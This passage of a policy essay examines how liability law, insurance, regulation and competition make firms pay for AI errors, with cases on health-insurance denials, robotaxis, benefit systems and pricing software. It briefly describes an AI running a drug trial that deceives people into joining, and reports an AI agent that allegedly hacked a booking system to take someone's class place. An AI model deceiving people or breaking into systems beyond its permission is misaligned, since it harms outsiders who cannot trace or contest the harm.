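Because nobody can collect full damages after a catastrophe, Weil proposes that courts award some of them after near misses. In one example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It divides that $2 billion among the victims, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

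The extra award covers the risk only if a near miss is certain to happen. If the chance were one in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer. Weil acknowledges that the method works badly when warnings are unlikely. American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, while in Weil's example they are 200 times.

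In *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua model a similar idea for AI products that could cause both ordinary losses and extreme harm too large to pay for. They find that setting liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it discourages some research and development.

If a firm's ordinary errors do $4 million of harm a year and its extreme risk adds $10 million that it will never pay, charging it three and a half times the ordinary harm makes it pay the full $14 million. But because the charge depends only on ordinary errors, the firm could avoid most of it by fixing those and leaving the extreme risk alone. That may be why Chen and Hua find that liability can't achieve the best result when research aims specifically at extreme risk, and that regulation limiting the risk can do better.

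### Harm that never becomes a claim

Many victims never sue, because the harm is hidden, hard to trace or too small for each person to justify a lawsuit. If only one victim in five recovers damages, a firm that pays every award in full bears 20% of the harm. Courts could multiply damages by five to make up for this, but they would need to know how many cases never reached them. Group lawsuits help when many people suffer small losses from the same error, as long as somebody notices the pattern.

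Tort law also leaves out some kinds of harm. Weil accepts that it can't handle political disinformation. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence protects people mainly from physical injury and much less from financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan would extend negligence to cases where an AI system behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer, which could include breaking into someone else's computers.

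As with the Medicare breach, fear of punishment can also discourage a developer from looking for harm, because its investigation may produce the evidence its victims need. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies on AI developers to learn about risks that few outsiders understand.

Ramakrishnan suggests legislatures could add penalties when a firm causes harm without having looked for it, or without having hired independent investigators. Another suggestion is to punish a developer after a catastrophe if it had failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer used. That could help safeguards spread faster, which they did slowly even within Knight Capital and Citigroup. It might also make companies reluctant to introduce or disclose a new precaution that competitors could copy only at great expense.

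Ramakrishnan thinks liability would be inadequate even with such changes. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 they were appearing, and the article calls for independent bodies with the power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### When the developer is too optimistic

A firm that can pay for the harm it causes, and certainly will, may still delegate too early because it expects less harm than others do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this problem with a developer and a regulator who disagree about risk.

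Suppose a developer would earn $100 million from releasing a system. The regulator expects the system to do $150 million of harm to outsiders, but the developer expects only $60 million. If the developer must pay for any harm that occurs, it expects a profit of $40 million and releases the system. If the regulator is right, the developer learns of its mistake only after the harm has happened. Guerreiro and colleagues show that charging for realised harm gives the best outcome when both sides agree about the risk, but not when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator.

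The regulator could instead charge $150 million before the release, based on its own estimate. This would stop the release, but the right charge for a trial is harder to set. In the model, the developer can first release the system to a limited number of people to learn how harmful it is. An optimistic developer expects good news from the trial, so it values the trial too highly and exposes too many people. To correct this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes. Developers would pretend to expect more harm than they do, because the correct charge is lower for those who expect more.

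Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide whether a trial is necessary, limit its size, and use the results to approve or withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, and the approach still works if the developer can't pay for large damages. Financial regulators already run similar trials. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed.

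The proposal works perfectly in the model partly because the regulator's beliefs define what is best for society. A real regulator may be too pessimistic and block a useful product, or too friendly with the industry and approve a dangerous one. The trial must also reveal the danger in time for the regulator to withdraw the system, which is unlikely when errors are rare.

Some developers limit their releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to a restricted group first, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite in a 2026 version of their paper as an example of the trials they model. But such a trial may still be larger or shorter than society would want.

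### Money posted in advance

A regulator could also collect money before a risky system goes into use. Mining companies in the United States already post bonds to cover the cost of restoring land, so that money is available if they go bankrupt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) proposes something similar for the most powerful AI. A developer would place money with an independent custodian and forfeit it by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. The developer would lose the money whether or not any harm followed, because a catastrophe could leave nobody to collect a penalty afterward.

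In Tan's model, two developers race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. If the winner's system is unsafe, the disaster hurts both equally, so its size doesn't affect whether they race. Similarly, the shared risk of a crash gave each bank little reason to hold back. A deposit makes a developer's potential loss depend on whether it or its rival goes first, because only the developer that deploys can lose the deposit.

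Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the system has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and a disaster would cost each of two developers $500 billion. In the model, without a deposit, the developers race for any prize above about $11 billion. The threshold that would be best for them jointly is about $122 billion. Tan calculates that reaching it requires a deposit of twice the harm to one developer, or $1 trillion, and concedes that such sums are impossible in practice. Smaller deposits would still raise the threshold, and one of $100 billion would double it to about $22 billion.

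These figures may be too pessimistic. In Tan's equation, the developer loses the deposit only when the system proves unsafe, which happens 10% of the time. If the developer lost it for every uncertified deployment, as Tan's text proposes, a $100 billion deposit would be enough to reach the best threshold. That is still enormous, but Ramakrishnan cites a report that large American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026.

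The scheme depends on inspectors certifying systems correctly. If they can't recognise an unsafe system, its developer gets its deposit back and the danger remains. Tan also accepts that a developer might willingly lose its deposit if winning would bring it lasting dominance. He would therefore combine deposits with an agreement to share the prize.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly includes software and AI systems. A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

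The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so someone wrongly refused a loan or a job by an AI system would have to rely on other laws.

It also places liability mainly on the manufacturer, not on the bank or hospital that delegates decisions to the product. The manufacturer can add the expected cost to its price, but a higher price discourages premature delegation only if it reflects how each customer uses the system. A hospital that lets the software act alone should pay more than one whose doctors review every decision.

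The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims sue delegators as well. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI easier to obtain and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Victims would still have had to prove fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Negligence claims against delegators therefore still depend largely on each country's own law.

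The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so victims mostly rely on state law. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability in California by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but victims must still prove the rest of their case.

American courts have begun to apply existing law to AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the main legal questions open. Axios reports that OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits over alleged harms such as wrongful death and mental distress, and that patients have sued health insurers for using AI to deny care. Most of the people allegedly harmed in these cases were users or customers, and fewer cases test what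 a delegator owes to someone who is neither.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurance could make a firm with $300 million of assets bear the full expected cost of a $1 billion harm. A policy covering the other $700 million would cost about $7 million a year if the premium matched the 1% risk. With the $3 million the firm already expects to lose, delegation would cost $10 million a year, and the firm would wait. But someone has to require the policy, because it would compensate victims without protecting the firm's own assets, so the firm has no reason to buy it. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or investors to back the system couldn't deploy it.

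Many insurers have instead been trying to exclude AI risk from corporate policies, which Guerreiro and colleagues link to uncertainty and disagreement about the harm. In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to apply its own. Berkley's wording for some policies excluded claims arising from almost any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which commonly covers injuries to people outside the insured business.

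When insurers exclude AI errors from cover, a large company must pay for its own errors, which gives it a reason to be more careful. But a small company becomes less able to pay damages, and its victims may get nothing. Exclusions also can't reward caution, because they apply equally to careful and careless users of AI.

Insurers have reason to fear AI because one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. House fires are easier to insure because many houses rarely burn at the same time.

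Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In April 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did in Armilla's initial assessment. The policy might therefore not cover claims over a system that was never good enough for the job. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in July 2025 with a plan to test AI agents against its own safety standard and insure those that pass.

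Insurers could use such tests to reward caution, by charging careful firms less or refusing to cover careless ones, but there is little public evidence yet that they do. They price car insurance using millions of past accidents, but they have few AI claims to learn from, and a model may change before they collect enough. If an insurer charged every firm in the example $1 million a year because it couldn't tell them apart, delegation would cost the risky firm $4 million, and the firm would still delegate.

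The history of insurance against cyberattacks suggests that insurers can improve their prices and conditions with experience, though slowly. For years they relied heavily on questionnaires that revealed little about how secure a company was. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many began to require specific protections, such as a second proof of identity when staff log in. Insurers learned from frequent losses that their own customers reported. They will learn much less about AI errors that are rare, or that harm people who never make a claim.

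## Which high-value AI decisions does competition discipline?

Courts and insurers make firms pay for only some AI errors, so how far competition disciplines a firm depends on which decisions the firm delegates to AI. A bank loses its own money when its AI makes a bad trade, but the applicant bears most of the loss when the AI wrongly refuses a loan. Five questions help to sort such decisions.

1. Whom does an error hurt first? If it hurts the owners, they pay without anyone having to act.
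2. Can the people it hurts leave or sue?
3. Can they trace the harm to the decision? Axios describes an Australian whose AI agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get into a full fitness class and bumped someone else from it. The person who lost the place would hardly have guessed why.
4. Does the harm show before the firm has banked the gain? If it shows later, the managers who chose to delegate may have collected their bonuses and left.
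5. Can the delegator pay for it?

When an error hurts outsiders, the firm can end up paying for only a small share of the harm if few victims find out what happened, few of those win compensation, or the firm can't afford to pay. Suppose 60% of the victims find out, half of those win full compensation, and the firm can afford it. The firm then pays for 30% of the harm. If only 5% find out, it pays for 2.5%, and it would pay for only 5% even if all of them won full compensation.

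The answers are matters of degree and depend on the law in force. A new right to sue or a new permit rule can change them even if the AI stays the same. Nobody has measured these shares, so the ratings in the table are judgements, mostly about American law in 2026.

| Decision | Who mainly bears the errors | Likely internalized share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading on the firm's own account | Owners | High | Losses reach the firm's accounts within minutes, as at Knight Capital |
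| Investment and acquisitions | Owners | High | The firm pays for its own mistakes but may need years to see them |
| Inventory | Owners | High | Unsold stock and empty shelves show within weeks |
| Software changes | Owners, customers and the customers' customers | Middling | Contracts often cap what a supplier owes |
| Customer service | Customers | Middling | Customers can leave, but small losses rarely reach a court |
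| Health-insurance approvals | Patients | Low for wrong refusals | Few patients appeal, and a refusal saves the insurer money |
| Hiring and credit | Rejected applicants | Low for wrong refusals | Applicants rarely learn that they deserved a yes |
| Rent and price setting | Tenants and other customers | Low for prices set too high | Customers can't escape if rivals use the same software |
| Driving | Passengers and other road users | Middling to high | Crashes are visible, and regulators can withdraw permits |
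| Public benefits | Claimants | Low | Claimants have no other agency to go to |
| Control of power or payment networks | The public | Low | A large failure can cost more than the operator is worth |

AI research carried out by AI belongs in the last row's company, because a disaster there could cost far more than any developer owns.

### Acquisitions: the owners' money, but slow feedback

A company that overpays for another company spends its own shareholders' money. Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz found that shareholders of American companies lost $240 billion when their companies announced acquisitions between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for each dollar spent. A small number of very large deals accounted for the whole loss. Some of the money went to shareholders of the acquired companies, but the two groups of shareholders together still lost about $134 billion.

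Markets punish companies that make bad acquisitions. Mitchell and Lehn showed in 1990 that companies whose acquisitions had lowered their share price were more likely to become takeover targets. Lehn and Zhao later found that in 714 acquisitions from the 1990s, 47% of the buyers' chief executives had lost or left their jobs within five years. This was more likely when investors had disliked the deal.

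A firm that waits five years for the result of one deal still learns little about the AI system that chose it. Suppose the AI's acquisitions return 2 percentage points less on average than those a human team would have picked, and the results of individual deals typically vary by 20 points either way. The firm would need about 400 deals, or a century at four deals a year, to be reasonably sure of the difference, even if it knew exactly what the human team would have earned.

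Competition can therefore remove firms that buy badly without showing anyone whether the AI was to blame.

The law provides another check by requiring directors to approve large deals. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held directors personally liable for agreeing to sell their company after a two-hour meeting, without studying what it was worth. The next year, Delaware changed its law to let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies now do. Directors with this exemption probably wouldn't have to pay damages for accepting an AI's recommendation just as casually. The board still has to vote, but if an AI chose the options, it may effectively make the decision.

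Acquisitions can also hurt people who own no shares. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought the payments company Change Healthcare in 2022, and a cyberattack on Change in 2024 disrupted pharmacies and exposed the data of about 190 million people. Two shareholder groups allege that UnitedHealth ignored the security lapses that led to the attack (Hughes, 2026, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*). They also claim that it rushed to integrate Change so that nobody could undo the deal (Potter, 2026, *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit*). The allegations don't involve AI. The shareholders are suing on the company's behalf, so any money they win would go to UnitedHealth and not to the patients.

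### Health insurance: an error that saves the insurer money

More than half of the people covered by American Medicare, the public insurance for older people, belong to private plans called Medicare Advantage. The government pays these plans mostly per member, so a plan keeps the money when it refuses an expensive treatment. Most plans require prior authorization, which means the plan must approve costly care before the patient gets it.

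KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that a stay in a skilled nursing facility costs traditional Medicare $16,000 on average. Suppose a patient who needs a stay and doesn't get one suffers $48,000 of harm. The stay is then worth paying for if the chance that the patient needs it is above one in three. An insurer that expected to pay for half the harm from wrong refusals would approve a stay only if the chance was above two in three. If it expected to pay for less than a third of the harm, it would never approve one.

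Real insurers approve most requests, so something restrains them, whether Medicare's rules, persistent doctors, appeals or the fear of losing members. The health department inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) examined decisions made by 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for skilled nursing facilities. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

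At these rates, insurers refused 120 of every 1,000 requests. About 22 of those refusals were appealed, and 21 were reversed. Nobody challenged the other 98. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that nearly all of the 98 were wrong. But if half of them were, the insurers wrongly avoided paying for about 49 stays, which would have cost nearly $800,000 at Medicare's average price.

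KFF, a health-policy research organization, suggests that insurers may also reverse refusals to protect their plans' official quality ratings. If an insurer upholds a refusal, an independent reviewer looks at the case, and the rating suffers if the reviewer overturns the refusal. An insurer that expects few appeals can therefore refuse often and back down whenever someone appeals. Even patients who win on appeal get care later, because an initial refusal delayed this kind of care by five to six days on average.

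#### How much of this is AI?

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with millions of earlier patients to predict how many days of care they will need. The inspector general found that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for skilled nursing, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed.

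UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides who gets coverage. But in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's predictions, with staff who missed it risking discipline. If the account is right, staff had little real ability to disagree with nH Predict, and UnitedHealth had in practice delegated to it.

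AI can't explain all of the refusals. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) complained that it had refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers averaged 41%. UnitedHealth told a court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for that kind of care, and the patients suing it offered no evidence to the contrary. Insurers can evidently refuse care without this program, and they had an incentive to do so before AI made refusals cheaper and quicker to produce.

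#### What the lawsuits can recover

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a fractured leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The company had paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, but that those who did won about 90% of the time. The 90% figure covers only the refusals that patients challenged, so it isn't the overall "error rate" that social media posts have called it.

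According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), federal law blocked several of the patients' claims. Two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith, survived because UnitedHealth's documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The court also ordered the company to produce records of its expected savings from buying naviHealth. An insurer might avoid similar claims by promising less, so these claims enforce a firm's promises but don't necessarily make it pay for harm.

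The damages may not match the harm either. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers describe one measure of damages as the amount members overpaid for their insurance, given how UnitedHealth handled claims. This measure spreads the award over everyone who bought a plan, including people who never needed care, and has little to do with how a wrong refusal harmed a particular patient.

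*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue as a group, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, four years after the case began. Permission isn't certain, since the same court refused it in March to patients suing another UnitedHealth business because they had no reliable way to identify who had received the care in question (Bloomberg Law, *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage*, 2026).

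Regulators may act sooner. Texas's attorney general is investigating UnitedHealth over refused care (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*). The company has also reviewed its medical policies, but the review did not test how staff apply them (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*).

#### Can patients go elsewhere?

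Members can change plans each year, and since March 2026 insurers have had to publish how often they refuse requests. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth refused 17% of standard Medicare Advantage requests in 2025 and Elevance 5%. But insurers only have to publish one figure for all kinds of care, so members can't look up how often an insurer refuses nursing care. An insurer can also lower its refusal rate by requiring approval for more treatments that it nearly always allows.

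Members who do leave after a refusal are likely to be ill and expensive to insure. Medicare pays plans more for sicker members, which reduces the advantage of losing them, but an insurer may still make little effort to keep them. In most businesses, by contrast, the customers who most need the product are the most valuable to the firm.

An insurer's incentive changes when someone else pays the claims. Many large American employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) reports that six such employers accuse UnitedHealth of wrongly approving claims. If both sets of plaintiffs are right, UnitedHealth refused too many of the claims it would have had to pay itself and approved too many of those its clients paid.

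### Driverless cars: strangers with a regulator behind them

Cruise lost its California permits and then its funding after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023. We might have expected market discipline to be as weak as it is for pollution, because robotaxis can injure pedestrians who never chose to deal with the operator.

Fines were a small part of what the accident cost Cruise. They came to about $2.1 million, mostly for how the company had reported the accident, and it reportedly paid the pedestrian at least $8 million. Losing its permits did far more damage than the fines, because Cruise could no longer earn anything in San Francisco from General Motors' investment, which had passed $10 billion by the time General Motors gave up.

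Several of the sorting questions have better answers for driverless cars than for insurance refusals. A crash is obvious, and the car's cameras record it. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios, argues that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software. The operator can also usually pay damages. California requires companies to show they have $5 million available for injuries and damage before operating driverless cars, while an ordinary driver needs only $30,000 of cover for injuring one person. An injured pedestrian may therefore recover more from a robotaxi company than from an ordinary driver.

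Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a good record on injuries. It calculated that over 271 million miles its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,025 (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). A separate study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*).

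Only added harm counts against delegation, so on these figures Waymo's delegation was not premature overall, though it may have been on freeways. On 18 May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company accepted restrictions and tried to fix the problem, but in November three of its cars entered another closed stretch of road near San Francisco, and a fourth appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows it has corrected the fault, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

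*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The regulator therefore restricted the company's service because of a risk before anyone had been harmed, which a damages claim normally can't do. The order's effects also went beyond California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas and stopped them in all five.

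The ban could do more harm than good if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. But cars that are safer on average can still endanger one group, in this case road workers. Passengers had little reason to punish Waymo on the workers' behalf, and driving past the cones might even have made their rides quicker.

### Public benefits: nobody to switch to

An agency that treats benefit claimants badly doesn't lose revenue, because the claimants have nowhere else to go. Two older systems show what can happen. Both followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but they made accusations without a person approving each one.

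Michigan began using its MiDAS system to accuse unemployed people of fraud in October 2013. The state demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds. A later review found that 85% of 40,195 accusations made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff played some part. Staff still let thousands of false accusations through, and the lower error rate doesn't show exactly how much they helped, because they may have seen different kinds of cases.

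The errors brought in money, which made the faulty system look successful. Michigan stopped relying on the computer alone in 2015, after claimants sued. It refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million, long after some of the accused had gone bankrupt.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated people's income by spreading their yearly earnings from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, which gave wrong results for anyone with an irregular income. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed benefits appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, so the government accused them of hiding it.

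The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. It later refunded the money, paid A$112 million in a settlement and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. Claimants had been winning at a tribunal for years, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. Insurers similarly avoid having their refusals tested when they concede on appeal.

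Those payments may have covered much of the financial harm, so the government might eventually appear to have internalized a substantial share of it. But the money came from taxpayers, including some of the people the scheme had wrongly accused. The officials who chose the system did not pay. No rival agency gained by having avoided the mistake, so correction had to come entirely from courts, journalists and elections.

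### Prices: when rivals delegate to the same software

A landlord whose AI sets the rent too low loses money straight away. If the AI sets it too high and tenants can find cheaper flats, the landlord loses money while the flat stays empty. Competition should therefore discipline pricing well, unless competitors' AI systems raise prices together.

Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. In an early version of the study, profit margins in places with two stations rose by 28% when both used the software and stayed the same when only one used it. The 28% figure is uncertain because the researchers inferred from price patterns which stations had adopted the software. But lower costs don't easily explain the pattern, because they would have raised a station's margins whether or not its rival had the software.

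In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential information to recommend rents to them. White House economists estimated that pricing software had cost American tenants at least $3.8 billion in 2023. By late 2025, landlords had agreed to pay just over $141 million to settle tenants' claims, under 4% of the estimated cost for 2023 alone. RealPage settled with the government without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to stop using competing landlords' recent confidential data.

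Most of an overcharge is a transfer from tenants to landlords, so it doesn't count in H. The harm to society is smaller and falls on people who live further from work, or in a worse home, because they can't afford the rent. It would also be odd to call the high price an error from the landlord's point of view, since the software did what its buyers wanted. Market self-correction works only on decisions that firms regret.

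### What moves a decision

Cash machines were much the same across countries, but the rules on who paid for disputed withdrawals differed. The security researcher Ross Anderson compared what happened when a customer denied making a withdrawal. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, so the customer did not have to trace the loss to the bank. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson found that banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud.

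The blackout of August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost an estimated $4–10 billion. Alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had failed without its operators noticing. Reliability standards were voluntary, so FirstEnergy faced no fine for breaking them. Congress made them compulsory in 2005, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The penalties give utilities a reason to be careful, but even a month of them at the maximum rate would total less than 1% of the low estimate of the blackout's cost.

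In health insurance, independent reviewers automatically check the refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers uphold on appeal, but Medicaid managed care and the marketplaces for individual insurance have no such automatic review. According to KFF's figures for 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces. The patients and treatments also differ, so the review may not explain the whole gap. It also helps only those who appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of refusals were appealed.

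Contracts can move harm away from the firm that caused it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, but CrowdStrike's standard terms, which its customers had accepted, limited its liability largely to the fees they had paid. The outage also harmed passengers whose flights airlines cancelled, though they had not agreed to those terms.

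When victims are too scattered to sue, a government could tax the activity. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that taxes can make firms account for the harm they now cause others, and that governments already know how to collect them. But a tax must be based on something measurable, and they suggest that discrimination and loss of privacy may be poor candidates. Excluding those would leave out much of the harm from hiring and credit decisions. A tax on each automated refusal would be easy to collect, but it would apply to correct refusals as well as wrong ones.

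### Is nearly every decision mixed?

One could object that dividing decisions into those that competition corrects and those it doesn't is misleading and tells a regulator very little, because almost every large decision hurts several groups at once and so falls somewhere in the middle. Knight Capital's orders moved prices for other investors, an acquisition can lead to a data breach, and an insurer that refuses everything will eventually lose its members.

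The objection is right about decisions but much weaker for errors. A lender's AI can approve someone who won't repay or refuse someone who would. Suppose each bad loan costs the lender $10,000, ignoring anything the borrower gains by not repaying, and each wrong refusal costs the applicant $4,000 and the lender $1,000 in lost profit. If the AI makes 100 errors of each kind, the lender bears $1.1 million of the $1.5 million total, or 73%. By that average, competition appears to discipline lending decisions quite well.

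Suppose the lender can adjust the AI to avoid one more bad loan by refusing nine more good applicants. The lender saves $10,000 and loses $9,000, so it makes the change. The refusals cost $45,000 in total, of which the applicants bear $36,000. The lender can keep making such changes as long as they are profitable, and its own accounts will show the AI getting better.

A high average share can therefore hide an error that the firm has no reason to fix, and competition may even push the AI towards making it. The lender with the fewest bad loans can offer the lowest interest rates, which will please the customers who get them.

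Size can divide errors in the same way. A robotaxi company can pay for every ordinary crash it causes, but a bad update that sent thousands of cars the wrong way on the same morning might do more harm than the company could pay for. Its record on ordinary crashes would be a poor guide to that risk, because the two have different causes. A regulator using the five questions would have to ask them separately about ordinary crashes and bad updates.
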